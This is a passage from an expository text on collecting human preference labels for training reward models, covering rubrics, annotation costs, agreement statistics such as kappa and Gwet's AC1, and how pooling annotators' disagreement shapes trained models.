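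HelpSteer3's annotators score each answer on five separate qualities. The scores capture some of the reasons for a preference that a comparison alone leaves out, but they require more decisions per answer. Meta instead collected helpfulness and safety comparisons under different guidelines and trained a reward model on each, since a refusal may be the safest answer and also the least helpful.

When a prompt is a conversation, HelpSteer3's annotators judged only the final reply, taking the earlier messages into account. The original logs contained ChatGPT's replies, which the team didn't want in its data, so it replaced them with replies from its own pool of models. A user's next message may therefore not fit the reply before it. The team inspected about a hundred conversations and decided that this was rare enough to accept. The average conversation and its two candidate answers total about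 6,000 characters, which take roughly four minutes to read.

A reward model trained on an old model's answers can become unreliable once the model improves, because the new answers have strengths and mistakes that the old ones lacked. Meta therefore collected its more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models to write the answers. This keeps the labels relevant, but it ties the annotators' schedule to the training schedule.

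### Rubrics

To write a rubric, an expert usually has to break an immediate overall judgement into separate reasons. A lawyer comparing two answers to a question about a lease might prefer one immediately and then list the reasons. Each reason has to become a statement that somebody else could mark as true or false, so the vague "handles the dates well" might become "states that the lease can end on 31 May at the earliest". The lawyer then assigns points by importance, adds penalties for harmful mistakes, and checks whether the rubric's scores for new answers match their own opinion.

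The simple rubric for the lease prompt fails this test because answer B scored 3 out of 9, even though a tenant who relied on B would plan to leave three weeks too early. A revised version might look like this.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the lease can end on 31 May at the earliest | 8 |
| Explains that the 60 days end on 9 May but the notice must run to the end of the month | 5 |
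| Says that notice must be in writing | 4 |
| Suggests checking how the lease requires the tenant to deliver notice | 3 |
| Gives a date before 31 May on which the tenant could leave | −8 |
| Claims a right that the clause does not contain | −5 |

These points follow the scale of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations for evaluating models. OpenAI built it with help from 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) describe one criterion that awards 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. They graded answers to about 3,500 HealthBench questions, which had a median of 12 criteria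 each. About 30% of the criteria described something to avoid.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the scoring rule. A grader adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, including negative ones, and divides by the total positive points available. Scores below zero become zero. Under the revised lease rubric, answer A earns 17 of 20 points, or 0.85. Answer B earns 4 points and loses 8, so its score of −0.2 becomes zero, which means a harmful answer can score the same as a blank one.

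Writing a rubric takes longer than labelling a comparison, but the rubric can be used to grade any number of answers to its prompt if a model can apply it reliably. OpenAI tested this by checking whether GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about which criteria an answer met. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. They used macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. By this measure the model could replace a physician as well as another physician could, but this is a modest standard because the physicians often disagreed.

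*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports much higher agreement on different medical questions. Its model grader scored 0.930 against the majority of three physicians, over 1,296 judgements. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 against the other two, with a fourth settling their disagreements. All the answers came from one model, so the grader might do less well on answers in another model's style. A grader can agree with physicians on whether an answer meets a poor criterion, so neither study tests whether the rubrics reward the right things.

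*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons against rubrics in law. A model wrote excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, and 51 lawyers judged them, sometimes by comparing answers and sometimes by scoring them with rubrics that other legal experts had written. The lawyers preferred the better answer in 66.9% of comparisons. With rubrics, they scored the better answer higher 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for rubric scoring.

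Much of this advantage may come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. The researchers reversed which answer was longer in 300 pairs and estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' margin over chance. Without the length effect, the lawyers would have picked the better version roughly 56% of the time, not far above the rubrics. Longer legal work can be better, so the lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to favour it. The rubrics often failed to distinguish the two answers, giving them the same points on about three quarters of individual criteria. This is evidence against these rubrics more than against rubrics in general, but it suggests that an expert can write sensible criteria and still miss what makes one answer better than another.

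### Tasks and simulated workplaces

A model that works as an agent needs an environment to train in. For the lease problem, an expert might build a mock letting agency with a folder of contracts, an inbox and a calendar, then ask the model to prepare a tenant's notice. A program would then check the result, for example that a draft exists, that it gives 31 May as the end date, that the calendar has a matching entry, and that the model sent nothing without permission.

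Building such a workplace can take days, but the developer can then run it thousands of times without paying for another label. The checks need as much thought as a rubric, because a program that looked only for the date would have the same gap as the simple pass/fail check. People may still have to do the demanding work of judging what the program can't. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, annotators read long records of a coding agent's actions to decide whether it had met a given criterion, so they needed to understand Python and Linux.

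### Review and delivery

Reviewers usually check a batch for quality before the developer trains on it. For Llama 2, Meta's reviewers could approve a demonstration, make small corrections themselves, or reject it and explain what the annotator should change. Comparisons are harder to correct because there is no text to improve, so developers tend to collect several labels for each one and combine them.

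HelpSteer3 has three to five labels per comparison. The team discarded a comparison if any annotator called both answers invalid. Otherwise it kept the three labels closest to one another, dropped the comparison if those differed by more than two, and rounded their average. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the closest three are −2, −2 and −1. These average −1.67, so the final label is −2, meaning the first answer is better. The final label doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the second answer, one of them strongly. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, a tie. The team published ties but did not use them to train its reward models.

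A vendor can deliver only the final labels or also include each annotator's label and reasons. Including them costs little more in storage and lets the developer investigate oddities later. HelpSteer3's annotators had to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words. Annotators for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* wrote one to three sentences of justification, which the researchers used only for checking.

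### What a batch costs

Suppose the developer wants three annotators for each of its 1,000 lease comparisons, each judgement takes ten minutes, and annotators earn $50 an hour. The 3,000 judgements would take 500 hours and cost $25,000, or $25 per comparison, before vendor fees and the developer's own time. At the same rate, HelpSteer3's 40,476 comparisons would cost about $1 million.

| Change to the order | Effect on annotators' pay | What the developer gains or loses |
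|---|---|---|
| One annotator per comparison | Falls to about $8,300 | Cannot see disagreement |
| Five annotators per comparison | Rises to about $41,700 | Can drop odd labels and still have three |
| Separate scores, adding five minutes | Rises to $37,500 | Learns more about why an answer won |
| Ranking four answers in 20 minutes | Rises to $50,000 | Gets 6,000 overlapping pairs at about $8 each |
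| Discarding ties, if 20% of comparisons tie | Stays at $25,000 | Keeps 800 comparisons at about $31 each |
| Reviewing each judgement for two minutes | Rises to $30,000 | Catches careless work before training |

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the actual time varies widely. The lawyers in JudgmentBench usually needed less than two minutes for a comparison, but they didn't have to check a long conversation or write a reason for each choice. Yang and colleagues valued all 242 hours of their lawyers' work at about $48,500, based on $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 for the rest.

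A pilot of 50 lease comparisons would cost $1,250. If it showed that half the annotators were rewarding answers that recommended a lawyer and half were penalising them, the developer could fix the guidelines that afternoon. If the developer found the problem only after delivery, it might have to pay the $25,000 again.

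## How agreement between annotators is measured

Inter-annotator agreement is how often, or how far beyond chance, different annotators give the same label to the same item. Developers use it to check whether their guidelines are clear, and researchers report it as evidence that others can trust their data. There are several ways to calculate it, which can give very different figures for the same labels.

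### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of answers about leases, with the answers in each pair marked A and B. Both choose A on 45 pairs and both choose B on 30. On 15 pairs the first annotator chooses A and the second chooses B, and on 10 pairs the reverse happens. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which they choose the same answer, which here is 75 out of 100, or 0.75.

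The raw agreement rate overstates how well two annotators agree, because two people choosing at random between two responses would match about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the annotators would agree if their choices were unrelated. If the first annotator chose A for 60% of pairs and the second for 55%, unrelated choices would both be A with probability 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 and both be B with probability 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so chance agreement is 0.51.

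κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

The annotators therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to pick the best of four texts. On one task, a researcher and an annotator agreed 44% of the time, and random choices would have matched 25% of the time. Correcting for chance gives (0.44 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.25, about what 63% raw agreement would give with two options.

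### More annotators and graded scales

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa handles three or more. Fleiss' kappa requires every item to have the same number of labels, but different people may label different items. It estimates chance agreement from all the labels pooled. In the lease example, 115 of the 200 labels are A, so chance agreement is 0.575² + 0.425² ≈ 0.51 and kappa is again 0.49.

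Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha allows some items to have more labels than others, which is common in large projects. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) nevertheless chose Cohen's kappa for the *HelpSteer2* ratings because few of their 1,000 annotators had labelled the same sets of items. This is a debatable reason to avoid alpha, which doesn't need the same people to label every item.

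On a graded scale, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and weighted versions of kappa take this into account. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so 1 against 5 counts 16 times as much as 1 against 2. Alpha can use similar weights. Weighted figures are often higher than unweighted ones because most disagreements are small, so the two aren't directly comparable.

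### When one label is rare

Suppose two annotators check 100 answers for safety. They agree that 92 are safe and 2 are unsafe, and each calls 3 answers unsafe that the other calls safe. Raw agreement is 0.94, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.37. Each annotator calls 95% of the answers safe, so their expected agreement by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance (0.94 − 0.905 = 0.035) by the maximum possible (1 − 0.905 = 0.095).

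Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, avoids it by using Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, that estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one label. Here it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / 0.905 ≈ 0.93. AC1 is based on the idea that annotators guess only on doubtful items, which are few when the labels are lopsided. A weighted version, AC2, suits graded scales.

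| Measure | When it applies | Lease comparisons | Safety checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any labels, with no correction for chance | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators label the same items | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several annotators, with an equal number of labels per item | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, gaps in the data, most kinds of scale | 0.49 | 0.37 |
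| Gwet's AC1 | Labels fall mostly in one category | 0.51 | 0.93 |

AC1, which researchers often present as a fix for kappa, has the opposite weakness, because it can be high when annotators agree only by chance. If two annotators clicked "safe" at random 95% of the time without reading the answers, they would agree on 90.5% of items. Kappa would be zero, as it should be, but AC1 would be 0.90. A high AC1 is therefore weak evidence that annotators can recognise an unsafe answer. In the safety example, eight answers were flagged by at least one annotator, and only two of those by both. A developer would learn more from these counts than from either statistic.

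Published data also show high raw agreement alongside low chance-corrected scores. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked whether papers gave annotators' country of origin, two people agreed on 88.7% of tasks, yet alpha was −0.052. Both figures would fit 71 tasks in which the two people agreed on "no" 63 times, disagreed 8 times and never agreed on "yes". In *LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark for personalised models, two annotators rated how human a set of queries sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 72.9% of the time, were never more than a point apart, and had an AC1 of 0.67. But their average ratings were 4.79 and 4.73, so most scores were 5s, and Cohen's kappa was at most about 0.26.

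*Llama 2* (2023) reports AC1 and AC2 figures between 0.70 and 0.95 for safety ratings, with an average of 0.92 on Llama 2's answers. Agreement was lower for models that gave unsafe answers more often. The 0.92 average may therefore be high partly because annotators rarely had anything to flag.

### Agreement before and after filtering

A project can also raise its agreement figure by discarding labels that disagree. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used much the same scale and filtering as HelpSteer3. Weighted kappa was 0.489 on the raw labels, 0.843 after the team kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pairs with the most disagreement, and 0.878 after it also removed ties.

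Some of that increase is automatic. If five annotators choose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three will always make the same choice, so keeping the three closest labels produces perfect agreement from random labels. The effect is weaker in real projects because many items have only three labels, so none are dropped. For the HelpSteer2 ratings, though, the team added two annotators precisely when the first three disagreed widely.

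Agreement on helpfulness in those ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. The vendor had clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, which could have improved the labels themselves. But about half of all the annotations never reached the final dataset, and the published figures don't show how much of the rise came from better judgement and how much from selective deletion. The kappa of 0.890 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference was also calculated after filtering, so it describes the final dataset more than how well 6,400 people agreed.

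*Diverging Preferences* (2024) calculates much lower agreement figures from individual annotators' labels: 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2 scores, and 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily make data better for training. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding, 2023) found that reward models for summarisation were more accurate when their training comparisons covered a range of agreement levels.

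### Published figures

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an early OpenAI study of summaries, reports that annotators agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On the subset that researchers had labelled most heavily, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the annotators were evidently not the main source of disagreement. Agreement among researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the answers first. Discussion can correct mistakes, but the resulting labels are no longer independent.

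InstructGPT's figures are similar, although, surprisingly, the annotators who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other less often than a second group who had not taken it. Anthropic, which had not selected its crowd workers for agreement, found a lower rate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that researchers and crowd workers agreed about 63% of the time, and describes this as poor.

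Later studies mostly use ratings, and agreement depends heavily on the task. *FLASK* (2023) had three people rate each answer on separate skills, and their alpha was higher for correctness (0.730) than for robustness (0.569). *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had about five crowd workers judge each of 900 assistant answers and compared each person with the average of the others. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) had people rate conversations for accuracy, clarity and satisfaction.

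| Source | Task | Who agreed with whom | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four texts | Researcher and annotator | Raw | 38–44% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Annotators | Raw | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking answers | Training annotators | Raw | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking answers | Second group, not screened | Raw | 77.3% |
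| Bai and colleagues | Better of two replies | Researchers and crowd workers | Raw | About 63% |
| *Llama 2* | Helpfulness, 7-point scale | Three annotators per comparison | AC2 | 0.37–0.55 |
| *Llama 2* | Safety, 5-point scale | Three annotators per answer | AC1/AC2 | 0.70–0.95 |
| *FLASK* | Ratings of separate skills | Three annotators per answer | Alpha | 0.488 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness, 5-point scale | About 1,000 US annotators | Weighted kappa | 0.465 at first, 0.791 in the final data |
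| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Comparison with strength | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.489 raw, 0.878 filtered |
| *Diverging Preferences*, MultiPref | Comparison with strength | Several annotators per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | Comparison with strength | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa | 0.890 filtered |
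| *HumanAgencyBench* | Ratings of assistant answers | Each crowd worker and the average of the others | Alpha | 0.320 |
| *Clarify User Expertise* | Conversations, 5-point scales | Participants | AC2 | 0.52–0.87 |
| *LUNAR* | How human a query sounds, 5-point scale | Two annotators | AC1 | 0.670 |

The figures in these rows are not directly comparable. If annotators choose each of two answers equally often, 73% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, so a figure that Ouyang and colleagues call "quite high" would look moderate beside the filtered HelpSteer results. Agreement rates also depend on how projects handle close calls. When Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement with researchers, they excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which normally raises the rate.

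A single agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used, how the labels were distributed, and whether it was calculated before or after filtering. It also helps to know whether the annotators were compared with each other or with researchers. Unlike agreement among annotators, agreement with researchers shows whether annotators follow the developer's judgement.

### The ceiling that noise sets

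Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict annotators' labels. Suppose one of two answers really is better, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one at rate e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Rearranging gives e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. For 73% agreement, the error rate is (1 − √0.46) / 2, or about 16%. A perfect reward model would always prefer the better answer, so it would match a single label only when the annotator was right, about 84% of the time.

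The ceiling on a model's accuracy is higher than the rate of agreement between annotators because both annotators make errors, while a perfect model would make none. A model can therefore predict a person's labels better than another person can. One of Meta's reward models for Llama 2 matched 75.5% of the labels in OpenAI's summary data, where annotators had agreed with one another 72% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model matched about 72% of labels, so it was roughly as good a predictor as another annotator but still well below the ceiling of 84%.

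Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check of this reasoning. On one part of the training data, individual annotators matched researchers 72% of the time, and the most common of three labels matched 77% of the time. If the researchers' own error rate was 16%, the independent-error model predicts a rise to about 78%, close to the observed 77%.

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. At the other extreme, annotators might choose at random on 54% of pairs and always agree on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time (46% from the obvious pairs and half of 54% from the others), but no model could predict the random choices, so the ceiling would fall to 73%. If annotators are equally accurate and judge independently, any mixture of easy and hard pairs puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%. Difficulty certainly varies, since Llama 2's reward model did far better on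 clear preferences than on near-ties. But pooling three labels helped with OpenAI's summaries, which it would not have done if choices on the hard pairs were purely random, so the ceiling there is probably nearer 84%.

Annotators also differ in skill. A flawless annotator and one who errs 27% of the time agree on 73% of pairs, as do two people who each err 16% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the strongest on the easiest.

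Shared errors distort the calculation more. Suppose that on 10% of pairs everyone picks the worse answer because it is longer, and that errors on the remaining pairs are independent. Agreement of 73% then implies that about 27% of labels are wrong, rather than the 16% implied if all errors were independent. A reward model that always preferred the better answer would match only 73% of the labels. A model that preferred the longer answer on those 10% of pairs and the better answer on the rest would match 83%, so a developer who selected reward models by their accuracy on held-out labels would choose the second model.

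Finally, there may be no single better answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysian participants which of three answers to a prompt were acceptable. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two of the three people who judged them. This figure also needs a correction for chance, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random approval at that rate would give about 80%. Still, people clearly often found more than one answer acceptable, and forcing them to choose a winner could produce disagreement without anyone making an error.

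Even where agreement between annotators limits how well a model can match their labels, it doesn't limit how good the model's judgement can be. Bai and colleagues compared labels on about 320 examples and found that their largest preference model agreed with researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, although it was trained on crowd workers' labels. Training on many labels can average out individual mistakes.

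### Consistency and validity

Agreement between people is different from one person's consistency over time. If a lawyer always prefers the full explanation of a lease and a tenant always prefers the short one, each is consistent, but they never agree. To measure consistency, a developer has to show the same person the same item again, ideally after they have forgotten their first answer.

Comparing how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other helps to explain disagreement. If annotators repeat their own choices 82% of the time, the same formula implies a slip rate of 10%. Two people with identical views and that slip rate would also agree 82% of the time. If two annotators agree only 73% of the time, slips cannot explain all the disagreement, and they probably also differ in their views or in how they read the guidelines.

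Agreement and consistency are forms of reliability, which is whether a label is repeatable. Validity is whether the label measures what it is meant to measure. Annotators who don't count the days in the lease question might all prefer answer B because it is shorter, in which case they would agree perfectly and all be wrong. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowd workers often preferred replies that contained web links, even when the links didn't work. When annotators share a preference like this, it would raise their measured agreement without making their labels more valid.

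Models that act as judges can also agree with one another without being correct. In *FLASK*, model judges reached an alpha of 0.835 with one another, against 0.488 for people. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023) points out that models may agree because the task is easy or because they are all wrong in the same direction. Only a comparison with something outside the labels, such as a calendar in the lease case, can show which explanation is right.

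High agreement is not always desirable. Coyne argues that agreement statistics are a suitable check when annotators stand in for the developer or give evidence about a fact, because they then have a standard to converge on, but not when annotators represent the public. If a developer wants to know how many tenants prefer a short answer and the tenants split 60 to 40, that split is the correct result, and guidelines that raised agreement to 95% would make the measurement wrong.

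## Whether disagreement is error or a real difference of view

When annotators disagree about an answer, developers usually pool their labels, either by majority vote or by training one reward model on all of them. The argument for pooling is that each answer has a true quality, which annotators perceive with independent random errors. As labels accumulate, these errors would cancel out and the pooled result would approach the true quality.

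In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that this works reasonably well when annotators understand the question in the same way, already have stable views about it, and fill in a form that doesn't distort those views. Some questions meet these conditions much better than others.

### A date, a preference and a moral question

Suppose annotators must choose which of two answers gives the right end date for a lease. The calendar determines the date, so there is a correct answer. If each annotator errs independently 16% of the time, the majority of three is right 93% of the time and the majority of five 97%. But if most annotators skip the month-end rule, their errors are no longer independent. When each annotator has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority of three is right 22% of the time, and adding more such annotators makes the majority even less likely to be right.

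When annotators choose between a short, brisk answer and a long, friendly one, there is no single correct choice, because an answer can be the right length for one reader and too long for another. Pooling their labels measures how popular each style is among them. Someone who likes brevity will keep liking it, so this variation doesn't cancel out as labels accumulate.

Finally, a user might ask a moral question, such as whether it is wrong for a landlord to evict a family to sell the house. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers. Even if these questions do, people's errors are unlikely to be independent, since people acquire moral views from the same families, religions and newspapers. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment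 regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. Collecting more responses would give a more precise estimate of this split but wouldn't show which side was right.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* examines why annotators disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read a sample of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each.

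| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The number of split pairs doesn't establish this, since about half of all MultiPref pairs would have had at least one dissenter if each pair's four annotators had each picked the wrong answer at random 16% of the time. The table is better evidence, but it relies on what the researchers inferred from reading the answers. Annotators also agree about many pairs whose answers differ in length, so a length difference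 in a split pair may not have caused the split. The most persuasive evidence is that in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2's, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other, which small random slips would rarely produce.

In surveys, people also differ in what they want from a model. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries first described themselves and said what they valued in a language model. They then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Some conversations could be about anything, and others had to be about the participant's values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They had no guidelines about what made an answer good, because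 the aim was to record their own views.

Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, rating their importance between 86 and 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of about 15. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their values, which received an average rating of 54 with a standard deviation of 26. What participants said they valued correlated only weakly with how they later judged the answers, so a developer can't simply replace comparisons with a questionnaire.

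PRISM is less useful for measuring disagreement about a particular answer, because participants wrote their own prompts and two people rarely rated the same text. It is also of little use for studying response length, since Kirk and colleagues told the models to use no more than 50 words. The sample included groups chosen to represent the British and American populations, but everyone spoke English and participants as a whole were disproportionately white, Western and educated. PRISM's main advantage is that every rating is linked to a profile of the rater, which lets researchers test how a different mix of people would change the results.

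Some disagreement arises only because annotators have to choose a winner. Chua and colleagues give the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, are reasonable answers. In their study, which let participants accept several answers, the third answer was the single winner for 14 of 107 prompts, but most of the people who judged it found it acceptable for 73. Ties may exaggerate this contrast, because 44 prompts had no unique winner and the analysis had to pick one. Still, a dataset that recorded only winners would make the third answer look far less acceptable than participants found it.

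Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third. Two annotators could then disagree about which answer is more helpful while agreeing about which is more informative. Better guidelines would address this, whereas training a separate model for each annotator would preserve the misunderstanding.

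### How the choice of method changes a model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether these differences affect trained models. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate five answers each to prompts about gender, many of which were provocative. The ratings covered toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher for Black participants than for white participants, and 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals.

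The researchers then trained seven small models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings raised scores for emotional awareness by about 0.05, as did training on white rather than Black participants' ratings. These effects are real but modest, and people within each group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 inside every group, so someone's sex, race or politics would not predict their rating very well.

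The way Ali and colleagues combined the ratings had larger effects.

| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that preserving disagreement is about 53% more effective than majority voting. But keeping every rating also supplied about three times as many labels, which could account for some of the gain. Averaging, which leaves one label per answer and hides who disagreed, did nearly as well. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come from keeping information about how toxic people found an answer. The last method did badly at least partly because it had little data. People disagreed about roughly 85% of the 1,761 answers, which would leave only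 about 260.

The rating scale had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The shorter scales came from merging the original ratings. The two-point version also dropped neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail.

The study used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of all the trained models, so it compared every method against one standard of toxicity. GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on 50 answers. The results are good evidence that throwing away ratings can make training less effective, but they can't show that a model trained on all the ratings represents more people's views.

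### What a pooled model does with a split

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and that nobody makes mistakes. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on their comparisons learns the gap that predicts a 60% win rate:

r_short − r_long = ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41

This gap accurately records the split, but optimising a language model against it can exaggerate the split. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model initially writes short and long answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The model then gives short answers 98% of the time, to everyone. A weaker penalty would bring that share even closer to 100%. The model would reproduce the original 60 to 40 split only if β were 1.

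Reward models can also learn to score two answers too far apart when annotators disagree about which is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, one model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner. The average gap was 1.34 points when they strongly disagreed, compared with 0.86 for pairs that most annotators considered tied. A language model trained on those scores would be pushed toward the higher-scoring answer almost as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

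Pooling comparisons among more than two answers works like an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. Their version of this voting rule scores each answer by the average probability that it beats another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data and that annotators compare every pair equally often, so real reward models only tend to rank answers this way.

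The rule can give surprising results. Suppose the candidates are a short answer, a long one and a rambling one. Sixty percent of annotators like brevity and rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the long answer first, then the rambling one, then the short one.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% against long, 60% against rambling | 60% |
| Long | 40% against short, 100% against rambling | 70% |
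| Rambling | 40% against short, 0% against long | 20% |

Although 60% of people prefer the short answer to the long one, adding a bad answer to the comparisons puts the long answer first, because it gets credit for beating the bad answer every time. The developer's choice of candidate answers can therefore affect which good answer wins.

It also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who likes brevity claimed to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, the long answer's score would fall to 40% and the short one would win. Contractors who label anonymous batches have little reason to try this, but people who know they are voting on how a widely used model behaves might.

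Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and might mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 point to the 80% of users with high incomes, who find it a small nuisance, and 10 points to the other 20%. Its average value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But mentioning the grant loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it about 1.39 below leaving it out.

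The same paper also proves that if differences between people add the same kind of random variation to every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value. This is a more precise form of the standard argument for pooling, and the condition may hold for many ordinary comparisons. It fails for the Pell Grant because one answer matters enormously to a few people. No method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because they don't record how strongly each person prefers an answer. Ratings can record this, but only if people use the scale in roughly the same way.

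### What role the annotators have

Whether disagreement is a problem depends on what the developer wants from annotators. Coyne argues that each of their three possible roles requires a different way of choosing them and of checking and combining their labels. In one role, annotators give evidence, either about a fact or about a community's views.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check labels | How to combine them |
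|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Compare them with the developer's own labels or with one another | One winning label is usually enough |
| Giving evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement between annotators | One winning label is usually enough |
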